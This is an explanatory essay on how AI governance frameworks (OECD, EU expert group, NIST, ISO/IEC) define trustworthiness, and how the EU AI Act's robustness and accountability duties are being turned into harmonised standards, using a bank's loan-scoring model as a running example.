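# How AI governance standards define and measure trustworthiness: accountability, robustness and drift

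## What "trustworthy AI" means and who defines it

Governments, standards bodies and companies call artificial intelligence "trustworthy" when it has certain qualities they think it should have: it works as intended, keeps working when conditions change, treats people fairly, and has someone who answers for it when it fails. The list varies between documents. Much of what regulators and auditors now use is based on four lists. These come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 states; an expert group set up by the European Commission; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency; and ISO and IEC, two international organisations that write AI standards together.

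ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) defines trust as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a system will behave as intended. People can have more or less of this confidence than a system deserves. Trustworthiness concerns what the system deserves, and the report defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", a definition ISO and IEC have since repeated almost unchanged.

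### A loan model and some basic terms

Suppose a software company builds a model that scores loan applications and sells it to a bank that receives 10,000 applications a month. The model uses facts such as income, existing debts and payment history to produce a score that estimates how likely each applicant is to fail to repay. The bank refuses applicants who score above a cut-off and lends to most of the others, and a loan officer reviews cases near the cut-off. Such systems are common, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use.

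Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its business under its own authority. A bank that built its own model would be both. The applicants are neither, although the decisions affect them. ISO and IEC divide the parties into producers, providers, customers, partners and subjects, so "provider" does not mean exactly the same thing in their documents as it does in the Act.

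Before selling the model, the company has to find out how well it predicts. It takes old loans whose outcome it knows and keeps some of them out of the training data to use as a test set. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the field's basic vocabulary standard, known as 22989, requires that test data not overlap with training data, because otherwise the model could score well by memorising the answers. The recorded outcomes are the ground truth. The standard defines ground truth as the value on the label and notes that the label may be wrong. A loan that a clerk mistakenly recorded as defaulted still counts as a default when the company scores its model.

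Accuracy is how close the model's answers are to the correct ones. The simplest measure is the share of cases the model gets right, but that doesn't show which kinds of mistakes it makes. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's risk framework, gives false positive and false negative rates as examples of accuracy measures. For the bank, these are the share of good payers the model marks as bad risks and the share of bad risks it approves. NIST also says the test set should represent the conditions of expected use.

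That last demand depends on the data distribution, which is how often different inputs and combinations of inputs occur, such as young applicants with low incomes and existing debts. If the company tested its model on salaried employees and most of the bank's customers are self-employed, the model's test accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy at the bank. The performance and distribution that the company records at validation are the baseline with which anyone can compare later measurements.

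A threshold is the value at which a measurement counts as a failure or obliges someone to act. The bank might decide, for instance, to stop using the model once its accuracy falls a certain amount below the baseline. (The bank's cut-off for granting loans is different because it sorts applicants instead of assessing the model.) None of the four lists contains a numerical threshold. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement, and ISO/IEC placed the specification of levels of trustworthiness outside the scope of their 2020 report.

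### The four definitions

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, which takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
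- accountability

Under the robustness principle, systems should function appropriately throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The accountability principle applies to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who play an active role in a system's lifecycle. The software company and the bank are both AI actors.

The OECD revised the text in 2023, when it updated the definition of an AI system, and again in May 2024. The 2019 version had placed two duties under robustness, security and safety: to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and to manage risk systematically in every phase of the lifecycle. The 2024 revision moved both to accountability. In a report to its governing council, the OECD (2024) argued that they belong there because they apply across all the principles and all phases of the lifecycle.

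The revision changed the substance of both principles. The 2019 accountability principle was a single sentence saying that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, which gave an examiner little to work with. Since 2024 it has also named things that an accountable actor does, so an examiner could ask the bank for, say, a record of the data behind the model or the risk assessment from before its launch. The robustness principle lost those two duties and gained another, that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "consistent with the state of the art" appear throughout and leave an actor a good deal of room to decide how much is enough.

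The European Commission's expert group had published its own list six weeks before the OECD adopted its first version. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
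- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The robustness requirement covers security, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Accountability calls for mechanisms that ensure responsibility for systems and their outcomes. It includes auditability (the possibility of assessing algorithms, data and design processes) and redress for people harmed by a system. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Developers and deployers fill it in themselves, so a completed list is evidence of what they believe about their system, not an independent assessment.

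NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) also lists seven characteristics, though not the same seven. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest, and accountability and transparency as related to all the others. Accuracy and robustness both fall under validity and reliability, and NIST warns that they can be in tension.

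The framework pairs its characteristics with four functions, or kinds of work an organisation does. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities across the whole organisation. The other three functions apply to a particular system. The bank would "map" by working out whom the loan model affects and how it could go wrong, "measure" by testing for those failures, and "manage" by deciding what to do about the results.

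NIST is revising this first version. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics directly concerns robustness or accountability, though the fairness characteristic is close to diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also been adding profiles, which apply the framework to a particular field. The overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) includes a July 2024 profile on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for one on critical infrastructure.

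ISO and IEC defined trustworthiness in one sentence instead of a list. Their joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, collected contributions and distilled the common elements into the definition quoted above. The definition reappears in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general vocabulary from which NIST took its wording for accuracy and robustness. According to the notes to the definition, which list twelve example characteristics, including reliability, security, quality and usability, the characteristics that apply depend on the sector, product, data and technology. Trustworthiness in this sense can apply to a product, a dataset or, in the context of governance, an organisation.

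Of the four definitions, only this one makes checking part of the meaning of the word. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page on which the AI subcommittee compared its own terms, gives the 2022 definition of verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils specified requirements. A note adds that verification only gives assurance that the product conforms to its specification. Someone therefore has to turn stakeholders' expectations into a specification before they can be verified, and the definition does not specify who. ISO and IEC count as a stakeholder anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. The bank expects few defaults, while an applicant expects the model not to refuse her because of a debt she paid off last year. If the specification covers only the bank's expectation, the model can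 pass every verification and still refuse her because of that debt.

### Where the lists disagree

The table shows where each list places accountability, robustness and monitoring. It also has a column for traceability, because the lists differ most on where to place it.

| List | Accountability | Traceability | Robustness | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2024 text | Own principle; a duty of AI actors | Under accountability (until 2024 under robustness) | Own principle, with security and safety | A lifecycle phase, "operate and monitor" |
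| European Commission expert group | Own requirement, with auditability and redress | Under transparency | Own requirement, with safety; includes accuracy | No heading of its own |
| NIST framework | Joint characteristic with transparency | Origin of training data, under accountable and transparent | Under "valid and reliable", beside accuracy | Under "valid and reliable", as a means of assessment |
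| ISO/IEC 22989 | Defined term; among the twelve examples | No definition | Defined term with its own clause; not among the twelve examples | Lifecycle stages: "operation and monitoring", "continuous validation" |

Some of these differences are trivial. For example, the twelve ISO/IEC examples omit robustness, but they are only examples, and the same standard has a clause on it. Other differences affect what an examiner would look for.

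Accountability is the clearest case, because the lists differ on what kind of thing it is. ISO and IEC have themselves published two definitions. Their 2020 report defines accountability as a property that makes it possible to trace an entity's actions to that entity and no other, which is a feature engineers can build. An "entity" is any concrete or abstract thing of interest, so it could well be a piece of software. In the 2022 vocabulary standard, accountability is a relation between at least two parties, in which a person or entity answers for something to another "through particular means and according to particular criteria".

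Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant, and the bank's log shows which version of the model produced the score, when, and from what data. That satisfies the 2020 definition. Yet the applicant may have nobody at the bank to question, and the bank may face no consequences for a poor explanation. In ordinary speech, few people would call that bank accountable. The relational sense seems better for governance. In its full form, it requires an actor to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The bank still needs logs to give a truthful explanation. The revised OECD text treats traceability as a means by which actors meet their accountability, which seems right. NIST's position falls between the two senses. It lists "accountable" among the characteristics of systems, but notes that accountability also concerns a system's external setting and that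 anyone seeking it should consider the roles of the actors.

The relational sense is harder to measure. An engineer can test whether a log is complete, but to find out whether the bank answers to anyone, an examiner has to read contracts, complaint files and job descriptions, and the result will more often be a judgement than a measurement.

Standards disagree about the scope of robustness. The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance "under any circumstances". No real system does this; the loan model, for example, will not perform as usual on blank forms. NIST's definition requires it only "under a variety of circumstances". A tester can apply that definition only after someone has specified the domain of use (the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is intended) and the perturbations (the specific changes to those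 inputs or conditions that the test will apply). NIST also extends robustness to unanticipated settings, where the system should at least keep potential harm to people low, though a test can cover only some of those settings.

The lists also differ on whether robustness includes accuracy. The European group counts accuracy as part of technical robustness, while NIST treats the two as separate properties that may conflict. For example, a change that makes the loan model less sensitive to small errors in the application form may lead it to make fewer correct predictions on forms without errors. A supplier's statement that its model "meets the robustness requirement" is therefore ambiguous unless the supplier names the list.

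Monitoring has the weakest place in the lists. None gives stable performance after release its own heading, and those that mention it mostly treat it as an activity or a phase of the lifecycle. This is probably because the lists describe what a system should be like, whereas drift happens to it later. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's own behaviour. NIST comes closest to covering it. It borrows a definition of reliability that includes a time interval, extends the goal to the entire lifetime of a system, and observes that organisations often assess deployed systems through ongoing testing or monitoring. NIST also warns that the data used to train AI systems can change significantly and unexpectedly, but it leaves the organisation to decide how large a change is too large.

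### Five kinds of document

Documents about trustworthy AI differ in how binding they are as well as in content, so it helps to check whom each one binds and what it requires them to do.

A principle such as the OECD's binds only governments, and only politically. The OECD can also adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on its members, but it chose a Recommendation, which carries an expectation that adhering governments will do their best. By the time of the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an article on the revised text, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, including the European Union. The article defends the choice of a Recommendation on the ground that countries need room to adapt the principles to their own conditions. That reason is fair and probably helps explain the number of endorsements. The software company and the bank, however, are only asked to follow the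 principles, and the text sets no penalty for ignoring them.

A voluntary framework is written for organisations rather than governments and gives them a way of working. NIST's is the main example. A bank may adopt all or part of it and stop at any time, unless it has promised a customer or regulator otherwise.

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known for AI. Such standards are voluntary, but an organisation that claims to conform must meet definite requirements, which an auditor can check. A successful audit shows that the organisation assigns responsibilities, reviews its risks and corrects its mistakes. It does not measure how many good payers its loan model refuses.

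Answering that question requires a test-method standard, which prescribes how to measure something. Examples are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, and the draft ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification. Anyone who reports a result as coming from such a method must have followed it. This lets the bank compare one supplier's figure with another's, though the standard need not set a threshold for what is good enough.

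The label "trustworthy AI" covers all of these. ILNAS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national standards body, lists the robustness series, the management system standard and a technical report on ethical concerns together among the main standards for trustworthy AI. The number of standards is also growing quickly. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) counted 44 published standards and 48 in development at the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI in July 2026, and 18 published and 35 in development at its European counterpart. If a supplier tells the bank that it follows the standards for trustworthy AI, the bank still has to ask which ones, since the supplier may have tested its model or may only have reorganised its management.

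A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and an authority can punish a breach. The AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers, with the most detailed ones for high-risk systems such as the loan model. But those duties are still general. Hallensleben (2026), in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, describes them as "broad requirements only", with the details to be defined elsewhere. Hallensleben chairs the committee that is writing many of those details as harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support a law.

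## How a principle becomes a requirement that can be checked

Before a tester at the software company can check a system against the principle "AI should be robust", someone has to decide which systems and disturbances the principle covers, how to measure the effect of a disturbance, and how large an effect is too large. In the European Union, several bodies share these decisions. The process starts with governments at the OECD. The EU's lawmakers, the European Commission, a standards committee and the writers of test methods then each add detail, and finally the company picks a figure and files its evidence.

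### From the principle to Article 15

The OECD's robustness principle names the situations a system should cope with but gives no company a legal duty. Article 15 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, makes robustness a requirement for high-risk systems and so a duty of their providers. It has five paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle.
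- Paragraph 2 gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods.
- Paragraph 3 obliges the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.
- Paragraph 4 covers robustness. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are possible means. If the system goes on learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation.
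- Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, including attacks on the training data or the inputs.

The software company now knows that the duty falls on it, and it has a rough list of disturbances. An applicant who types her monthly income into the box for annual income has made an error of the kind paragraph 4 describes. A credit bureau outage that leaves a field empty is a fault in the system's environment.

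The company does not know how well the model must cope with either. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability. Part of the difficulty is that "robustness" already has several technical meanings in machine learning research. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to bridge what they see as a gap between the Act's legal terms and the terms used in that research.

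Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a number. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Each provider chooses the value of its own thresholds, but an examiner can use dated documents to check that they exist and were set before the test.

### What the Commission asked for

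The European Commission then tells the standards bodies what to write. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is addressed to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. It lists ten areas, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". This requirement goes further than Article 15 because it obliges the drafters to write something an examiner can apply.

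The request is more detailed about accuracy than about robustness. Standards on accuracy must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Accuracy here means the system's ability to perform the task its provider designed it for. The share of loans that the model classifies correctly is only one measure of this. The specific instructions on robustness contain only one substantive sentence, which requires the drafters to cover everything in Article 15(4).

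In both areas, the Commission required at least a range of technical options that a provider can assess in light of its system's purpose. It did not ask for a pass mark, but it allowed standards for particular sectors, so a standard for credit scoring could in principle contain one.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds, or ways of measuring robustness, for every high-risk system. It says they should instead set general requirements ensuring that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". An examiner would then assess the provider's reasons for choosing them.

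Tamponi and colleagues think the JRC wants standards that are both generic and sensitive to context, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One group tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. The systems are similar, and both groups compared the same performance measure before and after the disturbance, yet passing one test would be almost no evidence that a system could pass the other.

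The comparison is a strong case against a universal pass mark, but a pass mark for one use, such as consumer credit, may still be possible. Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular domains beneath the general ones, with a shared repository of tests and benchmarks. That seems the better design, but it would require much more drafting by standards bodies, which have struggled to finish the general standards.

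### From a standard to a number and a file

The European standard that should come next in the chain does not exist yet. CEN and CENELEC have given accuracy and robustness separate parts in a series, the AI trustworthiness framework, numbered prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a database entry from an EU-funded project, describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers credit scoring, exam marking and border control can hardly set one tolerable error rate for all of them, but it can set out which questions a provider should answer and what to record.

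A test method makes the measurement more exact. One candidate is the third part of the robustness series mentioned earlier, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, whose draft sets out a methodology for statistical methods. The draft specifies how to carry out the assessment, but the user still has to decide what result is good enough. It also covers only neural networks, a narrower scope than the law's. Many credit models are regressions or collections of decision trees, and if the loan model is one of these, the company would have to adapt the method or find another.

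The company then chooses the largest drop in accuracy it will tolerate. Suppose the model gets 88% of old loans right in a test. To imitate careless form-filling, the company changes every applicant's stated income by up to 10%, and accuracy falls to 85%. The model passes if the company had decided beforehand to tolerate a drop of four percentage points, but fails if it had decided on two. At a bank with 10,000 applications a month, a three-point drop would mean about 300 more wrong scores a month if every form contained such an error. If the company had changed the incomes by only 2%, the model might well have passed under either limit. Neither Article 15 nor the Commission's request forbids any of these choices, provided the company can defend its choice as appropriate.

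Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information to assess it. An annex lists the contents, which include the metrics for accuracy and robustness, an explanation of why the metrics suit the system, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An examiner can establish from this documentation that the company tested with errors of 10%, set a tolerance of four points and measured three, and can repeat the test if she has the model and the data. Whether four points was an "appropriate" tolerance is still a matter of judgement. For credit scoring, the provider makes that judgement first, because the Act lets it carry out its own conformity assessment.

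### What a harmonised standard changes

A company may ignore the standards and defend its own solution, but following them has a legal advantage. Once the European Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authorities then have to disprove conformity.

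If a cited robustness standard existed and the company had followed it, an authority that thought the loan model fragile would have to show that the model broke the law despite meeting the standard. Without such a standard, the company has to argue that its 10% and its four points satisfy Article 15.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so each harmonised standard must include an annex matching its clauses to the articles of the Act. The JRC notes that a document containing only guidance and recommendations, with no requirements, cannot support the presumption. Even a well-known international standard may fail to qualify. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and found it unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management because the two differ on what "risk" means and what the system is for. International standards of this kind tend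 to protect an organisation's objectives, while the Act protects people. If the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it loses a little business, but the risk that matters under the Act is the harm to the applicant.

Getting a standard cited is a long process. Experts join the drafting committee, JTC 21, through their national standards bodies. When they have a draft, the national bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry. The committee then revises the text, and the members approve it. Finally, the Commission assesses it against the Act and decides whether to cite it.

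### Missed deadlines and a first standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was law, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. According to the JRC, agreement on new projects and their scope had often been hard to reach. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. Its replacement request, signed on 23 June 2025, moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

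The first draft to go through enquiry was prEN 18286 on quality management systems, which covers how a provider organises itself to comply with the Act. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft failed because it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the population-weighted count, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March to review disputed responses to them.

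CEN and CENELEC approved a revised text in mid-2026, on 12 July according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The Commission then cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and on 14 October 2026 it took effect as the first harmonised standard under the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a standard that helps companies show conformity with the Act, especially Article 17, on quality management. Its claim that the standard "changes everything" is too strong. If the software company follows EN 18286, an authority must presume that it meets Article 17's requirements, so far as the standard covers them. The company gains no presumption that the loan model is robust, because no standard covering Article 15 has been listed in the Official Journal.

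The drafts on accuracy and robustness have, if anything, moved further from publication. In February 2026, according to ETUC, prEN 18229 had two parts. Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness together, and the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission before the enquiry. The committee then divided the series. In March, as ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, a new Part 3 combined transparency with human oversight. There are now five parts:

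| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German enquiry period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | In preparation, with its scope published |
| 5 | Robustness | Separate project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The dates for Parts 2, 3 and 5 come from *AI trustworthiness framework* and related pages by DIN, the German standards body. The date for Part 1 comes from iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, which also shows that this step was originally due in February 2025, more than fifteen months earlier. The working group presumably carried over much of its earlier text on robustness, but DIN's page for Part 5 lists no draft.

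The split has also led to wrong references. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract beneath it is about transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has written a non-binding robustness guide to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive, and it also lists Part 2 as the robustness standard. A supplier that told the bank in December 2026 that its model "follows prEN 18229-2" could be referring to either robustness or transparency.

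### Why the high-risk duties moved

The duties for high-risk systems such as the loan model were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By that summer there was still no harmonised standard to follow, and many member states had not set up the authorities to supervise the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for both reasons. In its recitals, lawmakers argue that the added compliance costs of keeping the date would have outweighed the benefits.

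The new date is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than before, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Machinery now follows a separate route.

Accounts of the amendment give different adoption dates because it passed through several stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

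Providers never legally needed the voluntary standards to meet the binding requirements of Article 15. Without them, though, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" means, and each national authority would have had to decide whether the guess was right. The recitals give this risk of diverging interpretations as a reason to have standards and guidance ready in time. The argument for delay is reasonable, but applicants bear the consequences, because the bank can go on using a model that no provider has had to test under Article 15.

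Some applicants may wait even longer, because if the company sells the first copy of its model before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The recital on this point does not make clear whether retraining the model on new loans would count as such a change.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are finished. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the opening of its enquiry to citation. At that speed, the robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be usable on 2 December 2027. It could move faster, since a failed vote delayed EN 18286. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 under the terms adopted in 2025, so the Commission may have to extend it or replace it again.

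If suitable standards are missing, the Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to a complaint about the standards process, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

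### Private committees and public choices

That complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying. It argued that JTC 21 is writing rules with legal effect on fundamental rights in private, and that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open minutes and working documents to the public, and balance the membership better. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry and put detailed questions to the Commission on 26 September 2025.

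A research paper that Corporate Europe Observatory commissioned from a lawyer concluded that the drafting of harmonised standards must respect the rule of law, including transparency and the right to participate. It based this conclusion on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

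In 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making and would face value-laden choices with little experience of fundamental rights and no parliamentary veto over the result. With the loan model, for example, a standard could require the company to report the effect of form errors separately for young applicants, or for people with irregular incomes, or it could accept a single average. Either choice can look like a technical detail, but an average can hide that nearly all the additional mistakes fall on one group.

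The Commission accepts responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the final texts. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and it plans to judge finished standards against a checklist whose criteria include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But it considers the technical content the responsibility of the standards bodies, and it describes standardisation as a private activity driven by the market and by consensus. On disclosure, it argues that the Court's reasoning does not extend to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

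This reading of the case law is defensible, but it gives the public a right to see a standard only after the committee has made the choices in it. The Commission points out that any stakeholder can comment during the public enquiry, and that Parliament and member states can object to a standard after citation. But the right to object is much weaker than a veto, because the Commission itself decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

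CEN and CENELEC rely on their status as private organisations with their own rules. Those rules keep working documents internal, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The two organisations have made additional efforts to inform the public about JTC 21. They also have support from outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and expects it to strengthen protection against unsafe and unfair AI.

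The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It adds, fairly, that firms are the main users of the standards and have expertise the work needs. But the survey was voluntary, with 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC, which leads the group that ran it, cautions that the sample may not be representative. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with clients, which is what the complaint wants disclosed. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Publishing the experts' affiliations would settle most of this disagreement, and it is hard to see how that would endanger the sale of standards.

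Counting participants would not measure their influence. Consumer and trade union groups receive EU grants for standards work (on average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, across all subjects, not only AI), and an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on quality management. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. They can comment during the enquiry, but only the national bodies can vote.

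The complaint may understate how far the delegation goes on robustness. If the committee follows the JRC's advice, it will write criteria for choosing a threshold and leave the threshold itself to each provider. Open minutes would then show why the committee chose its criteria, but not why the software company considered a loss of four points acceptable or which of the bank's applicants it expected to bear the mistakes.

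## Who must answer for an AI system, and to whom

When someone at a software company decides that a loan model can lose four percentage points of accuracy and still pass its test, a regulator or a refused applicant may want to know why. Scholars of government use "accountability" to mean that they have a right to ask for the reasons, and that the company faces consequences if it refuses or misleads them.

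### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, court, regulator or parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

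A relationship that lacks any of these elements is weaker than accountability. A bank that sends a yearly report on its model to a regulator with no power to ask questions has just supplied information. If the regulator can ask questions but the bank can face no consequences for a bad answer, the two have only had a discussion. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible.

Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi applied this idea to AI in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023). They treat accountability as answerability and give it three conditions: the actor recognises the forum's authority, the forum can interrogate the actor, and the actor's power has limits. They describe each case by seven features: context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications. For the bank, the context might be consumer lending and the range its refusals over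 the past year. The agent would be the bank, the forum its supervisor, the standard the AI Act, the process an inspection and the implication a fine. Most of the other features change if the forum is a manager instead of the supervisor, so "the bank is accountable for its model" is incomplete unless it names the forum.

Responsibility, one of three words often used in place of accountability, means having a task. A data scientist assigned to test the model with misstated incomes is responsible for that test. If she skips it and nobody asks for the results, she has failed in her responsibility but has not been held accountable.

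Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm. Suppose a bank mistakenly records an applicant as a defaulter and settles her claim for €5,000, without admitting or explaining anything. It has met its liability, but she still doesn't know what went wrong.

Transparency means that information is available. The software company might publish its model's error rates, but a reader alarmed by them could not make the company reply. Conversely, a bank can answer fully to its supervisor by opening its files in confidence, while the public learns nothing.

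### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, sets out a cycle of work for an organisation's managers to repeat. Developers, sellers and users of AI can all adopt it, so it could suit both a software company and a bank.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | Evidence an examiner could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | The organisation's purpose, duties and aims for AI | Commitments from top management | The approved policy and proof that staff know it |
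| Roles | The policy and the work to be done | People with the authority to act and report | Job descriptions; the name of whoever approved a release |
| Risk assessment | The organisation's objectives and its criteria for acceptable risk | A ranked list of risks | Criteria with an earlier date than the ranking |
| Impact assessment | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Documented consequences for individuals, groups and society | The assessment and any design change it led to |
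| Controls | The ranked risks and a reference list of 38 controls | A treatment plan, and a statement of which controls apply and why | Reasons for leaving controls out; a manager's acceptance of the remaining risk |
| Internal audit | The standard's requirements and the organisation's own rules | Findings | Proof that auditors did not audit their own work; findings still open |
| Management review | Audit findings, monitoring results, changes in what stakeholders expect | Decisions on improvements | Minutes, and proof that someone carried out the decisions |

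In Bovens's terms, this cycle contains several accountability relationships. The tester answers to the head of engineering, who answers to top management at the review. Each forum can ask questions and impose consequences, such as refusing a release or dismissing someone. But the chain ends with top management, and nothing in the cycle makes top management answer to an applicant.

### Whose risk counts

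The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because the standard treats risk differently from the Act. ETUC confirms that nobody intends to harmonise it. CEN and CENELEC still circulated it until February 2026 for adoption as a European standard. A supplier may therefore be able to cite a European edition that gives no presumption of conformity.

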